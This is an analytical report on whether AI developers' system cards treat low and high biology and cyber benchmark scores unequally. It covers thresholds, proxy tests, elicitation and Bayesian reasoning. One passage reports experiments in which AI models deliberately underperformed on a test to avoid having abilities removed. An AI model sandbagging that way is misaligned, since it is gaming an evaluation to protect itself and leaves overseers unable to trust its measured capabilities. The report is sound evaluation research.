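# Asymmetric Interpretation of Benchmark Scores in Frontier AI System Cards

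## How system cards turn test scores into safety conclusions

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with an AI model, giving its test results and the safety conclusions the developer draws from them. The cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google devote much of their space to the risks that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and that it might break into computer systems or help someone else do so. Critics say that developers treat a low score on a biology or cyber test as evidence that the model is safe, but treat a high score on the same kind of test as evidence only that the test is a poor proxy for real harm.

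Take OpenAI's card for o3, a model it released in April 2025. The card reported four biology tests. On one of them o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that it had become too easy to tell models apart, and on the other three o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so still short of the level at which it owed the public stronger safeguards. It did not say what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion. (The words "on the cusp" are themselves a response to high scores, so even this example is less clean than it first looks.)

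### What a threshold commits a developer to

The level that o3 had supposedly not reached is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model against theft during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The framework also requires OpenAI to publish its test results and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary, and OpenAI does so in the system card.

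Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, continual searches for ways around the classifiers, and security measures (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Under the version of the policy in force from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. To release a model without the safeguards, Anthropic therefore had to argue that its abilities were far enough below the thresholds.

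The three developers word their biology thresholds as follows. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Google's wording dates from September 2025, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it beside the others.

| Developer | Help with known weapons | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
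| Anthropic | CB-1, successor to CBRN-3: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | CB-2, successor to CBRN-4: can replace the scarce expertise that now holds back novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Google | CBRN uplift level 1: gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, leading to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No published equivalent |

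Anthropic has changed its CB-2 threshold. Until May 2026, it covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised it on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the text in force since July, the threshold covers models that can take a specialist's place, and the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This lowers the bar for harm and defines the required expertise more exactly. Other companies' frameworks are changing too. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added a class of "tracked capability levels" in April 2026, and The Free Press Journal reported that August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

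Anterola and colleagues find that the three developers' lower thresholds mean much the same thing, though they warn that the agreement is only in the wording. The baselines differ. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. None of the definitions contains a test score, so someone has to judge whether a given percentage on a test amounts to "meaningful help" or "severe scale".

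### The tests

Developers cannot directly test the dangerous acts that their thresholds describe. Asking volunteers to build a weapon, or letting a model attack a hospital's network, would be the harm that the test is meant to prevent. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a public collection of dangerous questions would help attackers. Developers therefore use proxy evaluations, which are tests that stand in for a dangerous real-world task.

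The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues wrote 4,157 questions, and later descriptions of the set give 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of dangerous knowledge. One of the set's two purposes was to help researchers remove such knowledge from models. This may be why Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, think many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

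The research organisation FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether a model can help with ordinary biological research. Two of its parts appear often in system cards. Each ProtocolQA question describes a laboratory protocol containing a deliberate error and the bad result that follows, then asks for the fix. Cloning Scenarios consists of multiple-choice questions about planning and interpreting experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now score above the human level on Cloning Scenarios, but adds that the human figure comes with caveats.

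The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is much harder. Its questions cover problems in complex virology work and often include images, and its writers aimed to test knowledge that nobody can look up. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, which is the test's expert baseline. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative about real danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

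In a capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry an attack through many connected steps on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step range modelled on a company's network and call it the best public proxy for this sort of ability, although it does not directly estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

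An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's success at a task, compared with other available help such as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one design, in which non-experts draw up plans on paper. Some have the model from the start. Others work without it on the first day, and part of this group receives it on the second day to revise their plans. Comparing the groups shows how much the model helps people make a plan, and comparing the two days shows how much it helps them improve one. Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds more closely than the other tests do, because that wording is mostly about help. But they are slow and expensive, and a trial on paper doesn't test laboratory work.

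Most of the multiple-choice tests are now saturated in the sense that matters for a safety verdict, which is that models score so high that the test no longer separates safe ones from dangerous ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, but that study uses the word to mean that the best models have similar scores, whether high or low. A test can still rank models when all of them score far above the experts, but it may no longer show which of them are dangerous.

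### From the score to the verdict

In a system card, the developer uses a test score to infer what the model can do, then how much uplift that ability provides, then whether the model crosses the threshold, and finally which safeguards it needs. Each step requires judgement, and so does obtaining the score.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the strongest settings, and still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Elicitation can change scores a lot. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after letting the model make several attempts. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out.

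The next step is to infer ability from the score. Ho and Berg doubt that spotting a planted error in ProtocolQA shows much about handling real laboratory problems, because a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. *LABBench2* gives some idea of how much the form of a test affects scores. When Laurent and colleagues rebuilt LAB-Bench with open answers and more realistic materials, accuracy dropped by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. The questions were also largely new, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to realism, but it is large enough to justify caution about high multiple-choice scores.

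The step from ability to uplift is the weakest. A model may answer every test question correctly and still add little, because the same information is available through a search engine or because the hard part is physical work. Anterola and colleagues observe that existing tests concentrate on the stages of weapon-making where lack of information is the obstacle, and that there are no agreed tests for the later, physical stages. Anthropic conceded in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) that it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

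OpenAI is the most explicit about how it reaches a verdict. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical, though the framework does not list them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. It can also declare that the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. The framework does not describe a verdict of "not crossed" after a high score, but it leaves room for one by saying that verdicts also reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A low score can therefore settle the question, while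 a high score need not. This may be sensible, just as a doctor might order an expensive scan only after a worrying blood test.

Anthropic specifies less in advance. It says in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues, discussing an earlier 2026 version of the policy, write that this defers the decision to the system card. Anthropic then reports the score and decides what it means in the same document.

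Once a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, its framework largely determines the safeguards. A developer can also apply them without that finding through a precautionary designation, which treats the model as past the threshold because the developer cannot show otherwise. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified.

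### Who makes the charge

Three critics have objected to how AI companies draw safety conclusions from test scores. In 2024 Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes on AI and biological risk, objected that OpenAI had declared its o1-preview model unable to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, although the model had not clearly failed the tests. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, wrote in 2025 that the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually do not explain why results that "often seem strong" indicate safety. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the cyber tests in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, were mostly saturated, and that Anthropic neither named a threshold nor argued for its conclusion. Greenblatt agreed with the conclusion, but he relied on other evidence,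 including the assumption that the model was not a great leap from its predecessors. He said that with the card alone he would have been much less sure.

None of the three makes the full charge that developers count a test when its results are reassuring and discount it when they are alarming. This report combines their separate complaints into that charge, but the complaints alone don't prove it. A developer who never explains any result, high or low, does what Stein-Perlman describes but still treats all results alike. Proving the asymmetry would require showing that the developer relied on a test, or would have relied on it, while the scores were low. Treating high and low scores differently is also not always a fault. Ho and Berg themselves consider a poor score on these benchmarks a good sign and a strong one "highly ambiguous", and Li and colleagues said much the same of WMDP when they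 released it.

The suspicion persists because developers evaluate their own models and have a stake in the results. Ho and Berg note that AI companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, or to test for them too little, in order to avoid "safety-related frictions". OpenAI has faced such frictions. When it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model Astra, it also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the company's safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and mentions a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it has held back. But the pause also shows that a developer can act on an alarming result even when doing so disrupts its own work, so the incentive does not establish what any given company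 did. The incentive is probably also stronger for some models than others. OpenAI's framework notes that safeguards built for one release can often serve the next, so a high score creates the most friction the first time a developer's models reach a threshold, and much less afterwards.

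## What a low score and a high score can each show

Treating low and high scores differently is sound when a test measures something necessary but not sufficient for harm. For example, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but being able to swim a length does not show that someone can swim the Channel. If a biology or cyber test relates to the dangerous task in this way, a developer is right to be reassured by a failure and to conclude little from a pass.

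### The case for unequal treatment

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation with no model release of its own to defend, apply this reasoning to biology benchmarks. They distrust high scores because the benchmarks leave out much of the real task. Making a biological weapon takes manual skill that people learn only by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but multiple-choice questions test neither. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly argues that analysts should examine the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, and not only a model's knowledge of biology. Anterola and colleagues find the gap this view predicts. Models help a great deal with information, and the tests of that help are saturated, but their measured help with the whole process remains low and does not rise steadily from one model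 to the next.

Ho and Berg think the benchmarks don't give strong evidence that models can help amateurs build bioweapons, but don't rule it out either. They discount high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test less than other high scores because they trust that test more. They say that even people who think hands-on skill is the real obstacle should become slightly more concerned when models saturate tests of unwritten laboratory knowledge, since some of that knowledge isn't manual skill. This matters more now than in 2025, because SecureBio reported in 2026 that leading models had passed its human-expert baselines.

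A rule-out evaluation is a test easier than the dangerous task, so that clear failure is evidence that the capability is absent. Righetti argues that the test must be clearly easier than the real task and that the model must clearly fail it. In his view, OpenAI's tests of o1-preview did not meet these conditions. He thinks ProtocolQA is on the easy side, because choosing the right fix from a list is simpler than coaching a novice through real laboratory work. Cloning Scenarios is less clearly easier than the real task. Human experts need special software and 10 to 60 minutes for a typical question, and some threats involve no cloning, so a model could fail the test and still help a novice. To judge whether a failure is clear, a reader needs to know what experts score, what guessing would score, and whether the model lacked tools that a real user could give it.

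Researchers who write about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) ask for more. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual form of an "inability argument". Experts first list the ways in which people or AI systems could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out any of them. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training aimed at the task), and that the fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. It must also show that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyber attacks, also requires the developer to explain why its tasks are adequate proxies and why the results are enough to show inability.

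System cards seldom spell this out. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that inferring safety from a low score requires assumptions that developers should state and defend. One is that the testers have thought of every route to harm that an attacker might find. Another is that success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. This goes beyond Righetti's first condition, because a task can be easy and still be one that an attacker never has to perform. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability. If the developer wants a low score to cover its next model as well, it must assume that warning signs will appear before the danger does, and early enough for someone to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart think that some of these assumptions could be justified for human misuse, but that many cannot be justified well at present.

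### What Bayes' rule allows

So far the defence explains why a high score may count for less than a low one. It does not follow that a high score may count for nothing, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. Allen Downey's *Absence of Evidence* defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the observation is. Here it is the probability of a given score if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same score if it is not.

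Suppose that, before testing, the probability that a model is dangerous is 20%. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring low and a harmless one a 60% chance. All numbers in this example are illustrative. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 20 of those score low. Of the 800 harmless models, 480 score low. So 20 of the 500 low-scoring models are dangerous, or 4%, compared with 180 of the 500 high-scoring models, or 36%.

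The two results are tied together by an identity:

P(D) = P(D|high) × P(high) + P(D|low) × P(low)

0.20 = 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5

The probability of danger before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after a low score and after a high score, weighted by how likely each score is. So if a low score would bring the probability below 20%, a high score must bring it above 20%, though the two shifts can differ in size. In this example both shifts are 16 percentage points because the two scores are equally likely. The low score is still much stronger evidence as measured by likelihood ratio, since it divides the odds of danger by 6, while the high score multiplies them by only 2.25.

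Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which gives this rule its name, concludes that anyone who argues that an unwelcome result would mean little is also arguing, to exactly the same degree, that the welcome result means little. Treating the two results differently is still defensible, but only to a modest extent. A high score puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 36%, so the model is still more likely to be harmless, and "ambiguous" is a fair description. But that probability is nine times what a low score would have given.

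Real likelihoods are not available for AI models. *Notes on the mathematical basis of the UK Non-Native Organism Risk Assessment* (2008) shows the kind of data they would require, using an example with 25 species that are threats and 15 that are not. On one component of risk, 14 of the threats and 6 of the others score 4, so that score is 1.4 times as likely from a threat. Nobody has a collection of AI models known to be able to help a novice build a weapon, so the equivalent figures for a biology test can only be guesses. A developer that draws a conclusion from a score has still made such a guess, even if it doesn't write the number down.

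The table shows how the example changes when the testing is poor or the test is too easy. The probability of danger before the test is 20% in every row.

| Situation | Dangerous models that score low | Harmless models that score low | Probability of danger after a low score | Probability of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as intended | 10% | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Poor elicitation | 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% |
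| Saturated test | 1% | 5% | 5% | 21% |

Poor elicitation reduces what *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) calls test sensitivity, the rate at which testing detects a given level of danger. A larger share of dangerous models then scores low, which raises the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous from 4% to 14%. On the saturated test, 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones score high, so a high score hardly separates them. A developer can correctly call such a test uninformative, but a high score on it leaves the probability of danger at about 21%, close to what it was before the test and well above the 4% that follows a low score on a working test.

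*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related calculation for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. It compares a system that produces such output once in 1,000 trials with one that does so half as often. A run of 520 trials with no harmful output is 0.77 times as likely from the worse system as from the better one, so it is hardly any evidence that a system is the better one. A run with a single harmful output is 1.54 times as likely from the worse system. When the rates are higher, around one in 100 for the worse system and one in 200 for the better, the clean run becomes the stronger evidence. Finding no harmful output is informative only if the testers would probably have found it in a system that produces it.

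A developer can't decide what to do from a probability alone, because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks as rule-out evidence but adds that wrongly ruling out a real danger is far worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is ten times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, and that the safeguards work. They are then worth having if the probability of danger is above one in 11, or about 9%. By that standard, the developer could do without them at 4%, but not at 14% or 21%. It would also need them at the original 20%, so it could avoid them only with a good test result. A precautionary designation follows the same logic. Ho and Berg think the ambiguity of high scores was likely part of the reason Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

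### Four faults to look for

Unequal treatment can go wrong in at least four ways, each of which looks a good deal like something a careful developer might do.

A developer may keep its verdict after the test that supported it has saturated. It first reports that a model is safe because it scored low. When the next model scores high, the developer says the test has become too easy and repeats the verdict in the same words. In the example, the probability of danger has risen from 4% to 21%, but the text of the card has not changed. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), wants companies to say what results would change their minds, which would let readers catch this fault at once. Keeping the verdict is legitimate if other evidence is sufficient, such as an uplift trial or a harder test that the model clearly fails, and if the developer says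 that the verdict now depends on that evidence. It is also legitimate if the verdict never depended on the saturated test, though the earlier card should show this. Otherwise the honest course is to change the verdict, as developers have sometimes done. In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and that the case for safety had shifted to their safeguards.

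The mistake of trusting a low score from weak elicitation is harder for an outsider to detect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. After a project called Naptime built better software around the model, the model exploited 71% with one attempt per flaw and 100% with several. Stein-Perlman found a smaller gap on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research ability. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR, an independent evaluator, tested it, though Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable. He also criticizes companies for sometimes withholding useful tools, or letting a model fail because it gave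 up early or put its answer in the wrong format, when a real user could fix these problems.

A low score is trustworthy if the testers tried at least as hard as likely attackers would, for instance by training a non-refusing version of the model further for the task. Testers who cannot do that can leave a safety margin instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does this for a test of biological troubleshooting. Its testers used little elicitation, found that the models' error rates were already close to the danger threshold, and inferred that the models might be past it with more elicitation. Weak elicitation can also make a high score more worrying, because the model did well despite it. If weak elicitation in the example also lowered the harmless models' scores, so that 90% of them scored low, a high score would raise the probability of danger to 60%.

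Some developers may name a test's flaws only after a high score, for example by complaining that the test is a poor proxy for real harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts that contradict a claim outright, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about the inference from the evidence to the claim. The complaint about a poor proxy is a doubt about the inference. If the complaint means that the test has little to do with the real task, it applies equally to the inference from a low score to safety, and the developer should have raised it when scores were low.

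But some flaws do push scores in only one direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models may have seen similar questions in training, and that they can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics such as sequence length. Both flaws inflate scores, so they are reasons to doubt a high score but not a low one. A model that fails even with such help is weaker than its score suggests. Mistakes in an answer key usually lower scores. The same act is therefore legitimate if the flaw can only inflate scores and the developer shows that it probably did so for this model. It is also legitimate if the flaw was discovered only recently and the developer weakens any earlier verdict that relied on the test.

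The last of the four is to replace a test the model has passed with a harder one without restating the verdict. New tests are usually welcome. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), finds that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information, while a set of harder ones still separates models. But a test can only rule out a danger if it is easier than the dangerous task itself. If a developer keeps raising the difficulty, it will eventually reach a test that a dangerous model could fail, and a low score will no longer rule out the danger. The study also finds that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk, which is a reason for more concern.

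A developer can legitimately switch tests if it says what passing the old test implied, why the new one is still easier than the dangerous task, and what score on it would change the verdict. This may not remain possible for long. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that human experts write and check these tests, so once models outperform the best experts, nobody can supply the correct answers to anything harder. SecureBio suggests setting tasks that are too difficult for human experts, but such a task may well be harder than the dangerous one, in which case a low score would not show that the model is incapable of the dangerous one.

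### The reverse fault

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a high score as proof that the model is dangerous, but a low score as proof only that the testers were careless or the model was concealing its ability. This violates the identity, because if a low score leaves the probability at 20%, a high score must leave it at 20% as well. Yudkowsky's essay has an old example of similar reasoning. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how the accusers reasoned. If a woman was afraid in prison, they took her fear as proof of guilt, and if she was not afraid, they took that as proof too, because witches put on a bold front.

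CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, holds that tests can definitively confirm an ability but can never conclusively prove that it is absent. Barnett and Thiergart likewise say that tests put a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. These claims are mostly compatible with what Ho and Berg say, though they sound like the reverse, because they concern a different step in the argument. A high score shows that the model can do the test task (unless the questions leaked), but not whether it can help with the real one. A low score leaves doubt about whether the model could have done the test task with better elicitation. If it truly could not, and the test was a proper rule-out, then it probably cannot do the real task either. Which score deserves more weight depends on which of these steps is weaker for a given test.

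Barnett and Thiergart go further, saying that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. But weak evidence still counts for something, and the two accept that testers who consistently outdid the likely attackers could assess the risk of misuse, though they doubt that testers do so now. The worry about concealment also has some basis. CeSIA cites experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 deliberately did worse at arithmetic when they had information indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of some of their abilities. This is a good reason to check for concealment, for instance by fine-tuning the model, but a critic who assumes it without checking can no longer learn anything from a low score.

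The critics' pattern is right when the test is harder than the dangerous task. Suppose that 70% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones would fail the test, and that the probability of danger beforehand is 20%. A low score lowers that probability only to about 15%, while a high score raises it to about 79%. A critic may also reasonably ask for safeguards after either result, if the risk remaining after a low score is still too high given the harm a mistake could do. That argument depends on the size of the harm, so the critic can make it and still agree that the low score was evidence of safety.

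## OpenAI's biology tests from o1-preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI's safety framework at the time rated a model "medium" if it could help existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" if it could enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create one. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium, a month after rating GPT-4o low.

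OpenAI moved the rating to medium because it had found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. The new rating had little effect on OpenAI because it had promised no special safeguards at medium. If the rating had been high, OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards had brought the risk back down.

OpenAI rated the risk no higher than medium because, it said, creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was developing a laboratory test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released o1-preview before the test was finished. In the meantime, it used multiple-choice questions as "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks".

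These two statements are hard to reconcile. If models cannot replace hands-on skill no matter how well they answer questions, then no multiple-choice score could have raised o1-preview's rating to high, and the tests were irrelevant to the verdict. If the tests do indicate success in the laboratory, then good scores were evidence against the claim about hands-on skill.

### Three tests of o1-preview

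Righetti took the tests seriously as evidence and applied his two conditions for a rule-out to each.

| Test | o1-preview | Comparison | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 74.5%; final model 81% | Experts with the internet: about 79% | Probably | No |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 69.1% | GPT-4o: 66.7%; no expert score | Plausibly | Unknown |
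| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | Experts: 60%; guessing: 20% | Doubtful | Partly |

ProtocolQA comes closest to a proper rule-out test, and o1-preview did not fail it. OpenAI's chart showed 74.5% for a version still in training, and a note gave 81% for the final model. OpenAI (2024) had warned that figures for the production model "may vary slightly", but this 6.5-point difference moves o1-preview from below the expert score to above it. Readers could not have seen this from the card because OpenAI did not include the expert score, which comes from FutureHouse, the test's creator. The experts had internet access, but it is unclear whether o1-preview did.

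The second test, which OpenAI made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge, the practical details that published papers leave out. OpenAI described the answers as obscure to anyone outside the field. It reported that o1-preview "non-trivially outperformed" GPT-4o, although the gap in its chart is only 2.4 percentage points. Without an expert score, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether o1-preview's 69.1% was good or bad. It might already have matched an expert's score, since experts don't necessarily get close to 100% on such tests, partly because the answer keys contain mistakes. In one widely used set of virology questions, 57% had errors.

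On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing and expert performance. The test has only 41 questions, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the result is only just distinguishable from both guessing and the expert score. Righetti also noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported for this test were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement.

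Better elicitation might have raised the score. Human experts break these problems into steps and use DNA software, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without it. The software may matter less than expected, since the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such tools a month later and found "no clear effect" on this test. Working with a person may help more than the software does. On an earlier OpenAI test with long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone appears to have scored about zero. Those figures come from different documents, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between them.

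OpenAI did not report results on BioLP-bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. On that test, o1-preview scored 36%, against an estimated 38% for experts and 17% for GPT-4o, so its ProtocolQA result looks less like an artifact of the multiple-choice format. But the two tests do not always give similar results. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only five points below GPT-4o on ProtocolQA (48% to 53%) but less than half as much on BioLP-bench (7.1% to 17%). Tests meant to measure much the same skill can evidently measure rather different things, which is a reason not to base a verdict on any one of them.

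The only fairly low score therefore came from the cloning test, where a low score is least informative because some threats involve no cloning. Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to check, which other companies often did not do.

This does not quite support the charge of asymmetry, because OpenAI never dismissed ProtocolQA as a poor proxy after a high score. It left out the comparison that would have shown the score was high, and based its verdict on a claim about laboratory skill that the test could not refute.

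### "On the cusp"

OpenAI changed its position in February 2025, when it first described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The description appeared in the system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and OpenAI repeated it for o3 in April. Stein-Perlman objected that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly did not rule it out.

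His objection is sound. But OpenAI had said of o1-preview that models cannot replace hands-on skill. Once it had treated high scores as a sign that its models were close to the threshold, it could no longer make that claim unless it meant that models were close to replacing such skill.

The framework that applied to deep research covered forecasts of this kind. OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model that had reached the high level, or that it forecast would reach it, unless reasonable safeguards were in place by the time the model got there. OpenAI was therefore expected to prepare safeguards when a model was on the cusp, but it did not have to hold back a model that it still judged to be below the high level.

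OpenAI changed the framework the day before it released o3. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels to High and Critical, so a model that would once have been rated medium now had no level. The decision about whether a model was High therefore mattered more, because a developer unsure about a model could no longer express that doubt with an intermediate rating.

### High as a precaution

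In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It applied the safeguards its framework requires for High.

The designation counts against the broad charge that OpenAI explains away every alarming score. OpenAI could have called ChatGPT agent "on the cusp" too, but it accepted the burden of safeguards while saying that it had not proved the danger.

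But it does not show that the earlier verdicts were right. If being unable to rule out the danger was reason enough to apply the label in July, it would seem to have been reason enough in April, given how well o3 had done. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because an agent that can carry out long tasks on a computer may help a novice more than a model that only answers questions. Three more months of evidence may also have mattered. Or OpenAI may have been more willing to apply the label once it had the safeguards to go with it, since an earlier designation could have delayed o3. The public evidence does not show which reason was decisive.

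OpenAI has kept the High designation for its leading models since then, and its wording has become firmer. It said it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, three models from 2026, as High in biology and chemistry, which leaves open whether they were. OpenAI presented the designation as a finding, not just a precaution, for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 for biological research, writing that the model's evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical.

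### Were the harder tests a moved bar?

OpenAI was also replacing its tests while its verdicts were changing. It rewrote ProtocolQA so that a model has to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list. Experts score 54% on this version, compared with about 79% on the original. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8%, which is below the experts, although o1-preview, released 17 months earlier, had already reached expert level on the original version.

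The change addresses Righetti's own criticism of the multiple-choice format, though it looks suspicious. It also did not make the test harder for models alone, since experts scored about 25 points lower on the new format, although they were not the same experts who took the earlier version.

OpenAI did not use the lower scores to withdraw the High designation, the case in which a changed bar would have mattered most. GPT-5.3-Codex kept the designation although it scored below the experts. OpenAI was right to give this result little weight, because 43.8% is about four-fifths of the expert score and not a clear failure.

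OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in 2025. Scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used in their own laboratories, then added new errors for the model to diagnose. Because the protocols did not come from published literature, a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI gave the test to 12 experts and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold.

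This test finally had a threshold, published in advance, above which a score would count as a sign of danger. The threshold of 36.4% is demanding. A model could match the median expert and still score below it, even though a novice with a median expert on call would presumably have a good deal of help. A score above the threshold is therefore a strong reason for concern, but a score just below it rules out very little, so the test can be less useful than its predecessor for ruling out danger even if it is a better measurement.

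### The tests for Critical

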